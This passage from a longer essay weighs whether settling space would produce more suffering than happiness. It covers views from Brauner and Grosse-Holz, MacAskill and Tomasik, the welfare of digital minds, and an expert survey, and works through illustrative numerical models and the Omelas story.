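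Wild animals could matter more than either group, because there are so many of them. For every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon afterwards. Whether their suffering outweighs human happiness depends largely on how much an insect counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number.

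An example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a human has 10^11 neurons and an insect 10^5, and settlers take 100,000 insects per person. Suppose also that a human life is worth +1, and that an insect's life would be worth −1 if insects counted as much as humans.

| Weighting | One insect counts as | 100,000 insects count as | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 0.000001 humans | 0.1 humans | +0.9 |
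| Square root of that number | 0.001 humans | 100 humans | −99 |

Nobody knows which weighting is right. Settlers might also leave insects behind or improve the insects' lives, either of which could reverse the model's result. More importantly, the forecast leaves out digital minds, which could outnumber all animals, so it is a poor guide to what will happen.

### What later people might want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on a second argument, about what future people will want for others. They compare those wishes with what we would want after long reflection. Suppose we would decide that digital workers should be free. A civilisation that shared our considered values would free them. An indifferent one would ignore the matter, as would an AI that wants only paperclips. Only a civilisation with exactly opposite values would want them to be unfree for its own sake, and such specific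 hostility should be rare.

They also expect future people to be better placed to reflect than we are. Future people may be more intelligent, have more time, and use machines to experience what other beings feel. If so, their values should overlap at least somewhat with our considered values.

However, a civilisation could share most people's values and still create more suffering than happiness. People who think life is worth spreading tend to leave more descendants than people who doubt it. A civilisation that had lasted for a million years would therefore probably approve of spreading life, whether or not doing so was good. Its approval would give anyone who suspects that the doubters were right little reason to change their mind.

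People can also cause suffering without opposing anyone's values. In one of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's examples, some people want to conserve ecosystems and others want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Neither group objects to what the other values, but conservationists who fill a new planet with wildlife may cause widespread suffering there. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the two groups could find a compromise, such as Pearce's plan to edit the animals.

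It is also uncertain whether anyone's values will control the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Tomasik, who doubts that humane values will ever have much influence, because they have so little today. They reply that future people will probably have better tools for settling disagreements and getting what they want. However, those tools would also help people whose values are not humane.

### How much do powerless minds matter?

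The people in charge would probably do well, since they could satisfy their own wants and would gain from cooperating. But they might be a small minority. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to create many more minds as "tools", such as robots that can feel, farmed animals, or simulated people for experiments and entertainment. The balance of pleasure and suffering could depend almost entirely on what these minds feel.

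If the people in charge do not care how the minds they use as tools feel, the balance of pleasure and suffering depends on how those minds feel by default. For animals the default may be negative, because evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. Nobody knows the default for a designed mind. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the side effects of using such minds would be random, so that harm and benefit cancel out on average.

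Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic mainly because of minds that someone creates for the sake of their feelings. These minds could be orders of magnitude more efficient than sentient tools at producing pleasure or pain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, but only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a tiny part of it intense experience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more people to want to create bliss than agony, so the pleasure of minds created for their feelings could outweigh the suffering of the tools.

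This argument can hold even if most futures are bad, because the good ones can still raise the average. People in a good future use many resources to make what we value, while people in a bad one mostly pursue aims we don't care about and rarely set out to make what we hate.

### MacAskill's asymmetry

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill bases a similar argument on people's motives. People buy ice cream because they enjoy it, and they often help friends and strangers because they want them to be well. Sadists exist, but people seldom cause harm for its own sake. A patient accepts a painful operation to get better, and a meat eater wants the taste rather than the animal's pain.

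MacAskill then compares the best possible future, which he calls "eutopia", with the worst, "anti-eutopia". He thinks the worst future would be more bad than the best would be good. But people have obvious reasons to work towards a eutopia, and it is hard to explain why they would devote most of their resources to misery. He concludes that eutopia is so much more likely that it outweighs anti-eutopia.

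This comparison leaves out futures in which nobody tries to maximise either happiness or misery. Evolution may have produced more pain than pleasure in animals, though nobody intended their pain. Settlers could also spread unintended suffering by bringing living things and powerful computers to places that had neither.

How much these middling futures matter depends on *k*, the efficiency of hedonium compared with ordinary minds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all energy goes to hedonium and a 0.01% chance that it all goes to dolorium. Otherwise, all energy goes to ordinary minds that are slightly miserable, at −1 per unit of energy.

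| *k* | From hedonium | From dolorium | From ordinary minds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +10 | −0.1 | −0.99 | +8.9 |
| 100 | +1 | −0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.1 | −0.001 | −0.99 | −0.9 |

MacAskill can safely ignore the middling futures when *k* = 1,000, but they determine the result when *k* = 10, even though anti-eutopia is a hundred times less likely than eutopia.

People who reject hedonism have another reason to doubt the asymmetry. If a good life needs freedom, friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure, someone who sets out to create good lives can easily miss one of them, whereas agony is bad on its own. Many people would think a universe of mindless bliss only slightly good, but almost everyone would think a universe of mindless pain terrible. On this view, a half-successful attempt to create value might produce very little of it, while any accidental suffering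 would still be fully bad.

### How suffering arises when nobody wants it

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes several ways in which well-meaning settlers could multiply suffering.

A post-human civilisation might spread wild animals to other planets. Some people would want forests on Mars, and others consider it a duty to carry life to dead planets. The animals would suffer from hunger and disease as a side effect. Tomasik himself doubts that this will be the main problem, because making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, and he expects digital minds, which don't need habitable planets, within a few hundred years at most.

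They might also run simulations. A scientist could simulate evolution on a vast number of imaginary planets to estimate what aliens are like, and these simulations could include countless animals that die soon after birth. An AI preparing for war could simulate many possible battles before choosing a plan. Both would want accurate predictions, and an accurate model of a wounded animal or soldier might feel pain.

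The third possibility is what Tomasik calls *suffering subroutines*, parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer. A large AI might use many small programs that learn from reward and punishment. If some of them resembled the processes that produce pain in a brain, running them could cause suffering on an enormous scale. The AI's owners would want only the results, and might never suspect that the programs could suffer.

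Tomasik adds that the largest source of suffering may be something nobody has thought of yet. He estimates about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside any compromises between people with different values. This estimate does not count pleasure, so it is compatible with a future in which pleasure exceeds suffering a thousandfold and does not contradict Brauner and Grosse-Holz.

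His main reason is the amount of energy available. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose settlers ended all suffering on Earth, then used all the Sun's energy to run computers. Total suffering would still rise unless those computers produced less than about half a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as Earth does now. Settlers would therefore find it hard to reduce the total by rescuing animals, whether on Earth or around other stars. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering creatures on other planets, but nobody has found such creatures, and environmentalists might object to interfering with them.

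The energy argument assumes that computers would contain at least a trace of suffering. Designers who understood what causes pain might be able to eliminate it completely, and the amount of energy would then make no difference.

### Is factory farming a good guide?

Factory farming is the main precedent for suffering that few people want. Farmers breed broiler chickens to grow quickly, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that the birds may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't support their weight. Most people around the world say they are concerned about farm animals, although indirect questioning suggests they care less than they say. Yet global meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years.

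Breeding chickens for meat probably lowered their welfare, which gives some reason to doubt that such side effects are random. Their wild relatives, red jungle fowl, may well have better lives. The welfare of digital workers could fall in the same way. A company might use an automated search to find the mind that does a job best, then copy that mind into harsher jobs because designing a new one would cost more. The company would have no commercial reason to adjust the mind's feelings unless they affected its work.

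Someone could reply that a harsher job need not make the worker's life bad, since a mind designed to feel +30 in an easy job might still feel +15 in a hard one. To judge this, we would need to compare the mind's whole life with never having existed, and we know too little about digital minds to do so.

Another difference is the cost of improving welfare. A farmer who gives every hen more room must pay for it on each farm. If a digital mind's hedonic tone were a setting in its program, an engineer could change it once and copy the result for almost nothing. Suppose employers would accept a 1% increase in costs to have happy workers. If happiness raised costs by 5%, they would do nothing, but if it raised them by 0.01%, nearly all of them would pay. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that a little concern for digital minds could prevent most of their suffering with little loss of productivity.

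Cheap control would not be enough in at least three situations:

- **Pain is useful.** If suffering made a mind work better, removing it would reduce output. An accurate simulation of an injured animal might also have to include the pain.
- **Nobody knows the mind can feel.** An engineer will not fix a problem she doesn't believe exists. The reward signals that programmers can see need not correspond to pleasure or pain.
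- **Competition lasts a very long time.** Even a tiny saving from ignoring welfare would eventually favour groups that ignore it, just as selection favours uploads that only work over those that also play.

So the precedent is weaker where people know about the suffering and can easily remove it. But it may lead us to underestimate the suffering of minds whose feelings nobody recognises, since people at least know that chickens are alive and can hear them cry out.

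### What experts expect for digital minds

Caviola and Saad collected some direct forecasts in February and March 2025 by surveying 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's.

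| Forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| Someone will create one by 2050 | 50% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% |

For later questions, including those about welfare, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers suggested that within five years of that date, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

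Participants disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive, neutral or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Optimists expected designers to aim for well-being, or digital minds to modify themselves. Pessimists pointed to mistreatment, suffering during training, and designers who ignore welfare. Most participants thought only a small share of welfare would arise before a system's release, but a few worried that intense suffering in training could outweigh everything felt afterwards.

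Other answers help to explain the disagreement. Participants were divided on whether people would create digital minds on purpose or as a by-product of something else, which is also the main point on which MacAskill and Tomasik disagree. Participants expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade, and the public to underestimate how much these minds can feel. They thought moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm might develop within ten years of the first one being created.

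These forecasts are weak evidence about welfare in distant galaxies. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The seven professional forecasters put the chance of a digital mind by 2040 at 15%, compared with 50.5% among specialists in digital minds. The welfare questions also concern early machine-learning systems, and minds designed a million years later might have little in common with them. Still, people who have studied the subject disagree about whether the first digital minds will be happy, so it is too early to be confident about later ones.

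### Where suffering could come from

The power to edit minds affects each source of suffering differently.

| Source | Example | Effect of the power to edit minds |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A vengeful movement punishes copies of its enemies | Raises it, because victims can be copied, kept alive and made more sensitive |
| Incidental | A company runs miserable digital workers | Lowers it where people notice and the remedy is cheap, but can raise it by multiplying minds that nobody thinks can feel |
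| Conflict | A faction threatens to make dolorium | Mostly raises it, because dolorium is a more potent threat than ordinary cruelty |
| Accident | A fault turns a design for bliss into one for agony | Could go either way, since engineers can test and repair designs, but one fault may spread to every copy |

Incidental suffering is probably the kind most likely to fall, because hardly anyone would defend it if removing it took almost no resources. It may also be the most common kind, since every civilisation needs work done but few need to punish enemies.

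Suffering caused deliberately or by conflict might use little energy but still make up most of the total if dolorium is as potent as Shulman expects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect extortion to involve few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. But an extorter can gain from a threat that is bad for everyone else. And if dolorium is 1,000 times as potent as ordinary minds, even using 0.1% of the energy for it would matter.

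Accidents are especially dangerous when making hedonium because a fault in a standard design would be repeated in every copy. It could affect a whole galaxy before anyone noticed, whereas a fault in one worker's mind harms only that worker. If the fault turned pleasure into suffering, the makers would have unintentionally produced dolorium.

### Could later generations stop, and who would replace them?

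One response to this uncertainty is to leave the decision to people who know more. If humanity survives, later generations can still choose not to settle space, whereas extinction removes the choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this *option value* is real but fairly small. In their example, reflection is equally likely to lead us to a suffering-focused view or to a balanced one that also values happiness. The settlers are equally likely to be indifferent or to have exactly the values we would reach through reflection.

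| The view we would reach | Value with indifferent settlers | Value with good settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to go |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

If nobody can change course, the average is −3.75. If good settlers stay at home when they conclude that going would be harmful, the average rises to −1.25. Their staying prevents the loss of 10 but not the loss of 100, because the indifferent settlers see no reason to stop. Tomasik makes the same objection, as he expects that most people who discovered a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

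If humans don't settle space, aliens or another species from Earth could do so instead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our considered values are probably closer to those of our descendants than to those of other species. They argue that people who are pessimistic about human settlers should therefore be even more pessimistic about non-human ones.

Tomasik works out how likely the alternatives would have to be. Suppose humane settlers cause −0.5 units of harm and aliens cause −1. If there is an even chance that humane values lose control of human settlement, and the harm is then also −1, the expected harm from human settlement is

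0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

Human settlement would be the lesser evil only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take our place were above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. Aliens who arrived much later would also reach fewer galaxies, so they might do less harm in total. He adds that humans could cause more suffering than aliens, because humans would probably simulate minds more like their own, which would be more likely to feel pain as we know it.

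### Opposite verdicts from one forecast

People can agree on how likely each outcome is and still disagree about whether the future is worth having. Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, illustrates this with a 1973 story by Ursula K. Le Guin about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. Some citizens accept this, and others walk away. Tomasik argues that a settled universe would almost certainly contain more suffering relative to happiness than Omelas, so anyone who rejects Omelas should reconsider supporting space settlement.

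But people reject Omelas for different reasons. Suppose it has 100,000 citizens at +5 and one child at −10. Someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight of happiness would still approve of the city, since its happiness totals 500,000 and its weighted suffering only 200. To reject it on weights alone, she would have to give suffering more than 50,000 times the weight of happiness. Those who walk away may instead believe that no amount of happiness can make up for such misery, or that it is unfair for one child to bear it all. The objection about fairness would disappear if every citizen suffered a little for the sake of their own happiness. Tomasik now believes that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, but when he read the story in 2006, he thought its critics were overlooking how much joy the city contained.

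A less extreme weight can also reverse the verdict when the forecast contains more suffering. Suppose two people accept these invented figures:

| Future | Probability | Pleasure | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people create bliss on purpose | 40% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Most people are indifferent | 55% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dolorium spreads through conflict or accident | 5% | 0 | 20 |

The expected pleasure is 4.55 and the expected suffering is about 2.03. A classical utilitarian scores the future at +2.5, even though the most likely outcome is slightly bad. Anyone who gives suffering more than about 2.2 times the weight of pleasure gets a negative total. At weights of 4 and 10, the two ends of MacAskill's range, the totals are −3.6 and −15.7.

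The two may still agree about what to do. The third future is unlikely, but it accounts for about half of the expected suffering. Replacing it with an empty universe would raise the classical utilitarian's score from +2.5 to +3.5. It would raise the score of someone who gives suffering a weight of 4 from −3.6 to about +0.5, and she would then favour the future she had rejected.

A person with a weight of 10 would still reject it, and so would anyone who thinks that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Such people often object that the classical view accepts the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*. Suppose one world contains a billion people at +10 who never suffer. Another contains a billion people at −10 and more than two trillion at +0.01. The second world has the higher total, so a classical utilitarian has to prefer it. Weighting suffering twentyfold only raises the number of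 people needed at +0.01 to about 21 trillion. Avoiding the conclusion altogether requires a stronger principle, such as that mild pleasures can never make up for agony. The comparison may be relevant to hedonium, because the most efficient kind might consist of mild pleasures.

*Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* suggests that, given how bad the future could be, human extinction may be the lesser evil. Its authors had agreed to argue against reducing extinction risk before they began their research, so the paper shows that a critic can defend this conclusion, but not that they reached it by weighing the evidence.

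Even someone who accepts that conclusion has good reasons not to try to stop settlement by force. Tomasik thinks trying this would almost certainly fail and would turn people against those who want to reduce suffering. He would rather let others settle space in return for safeguards, such as a promise not to spread wildlife or run painful simulations. Classical utilitarians could accept most of these terms, because suffering also lowers the total they want to maximise.
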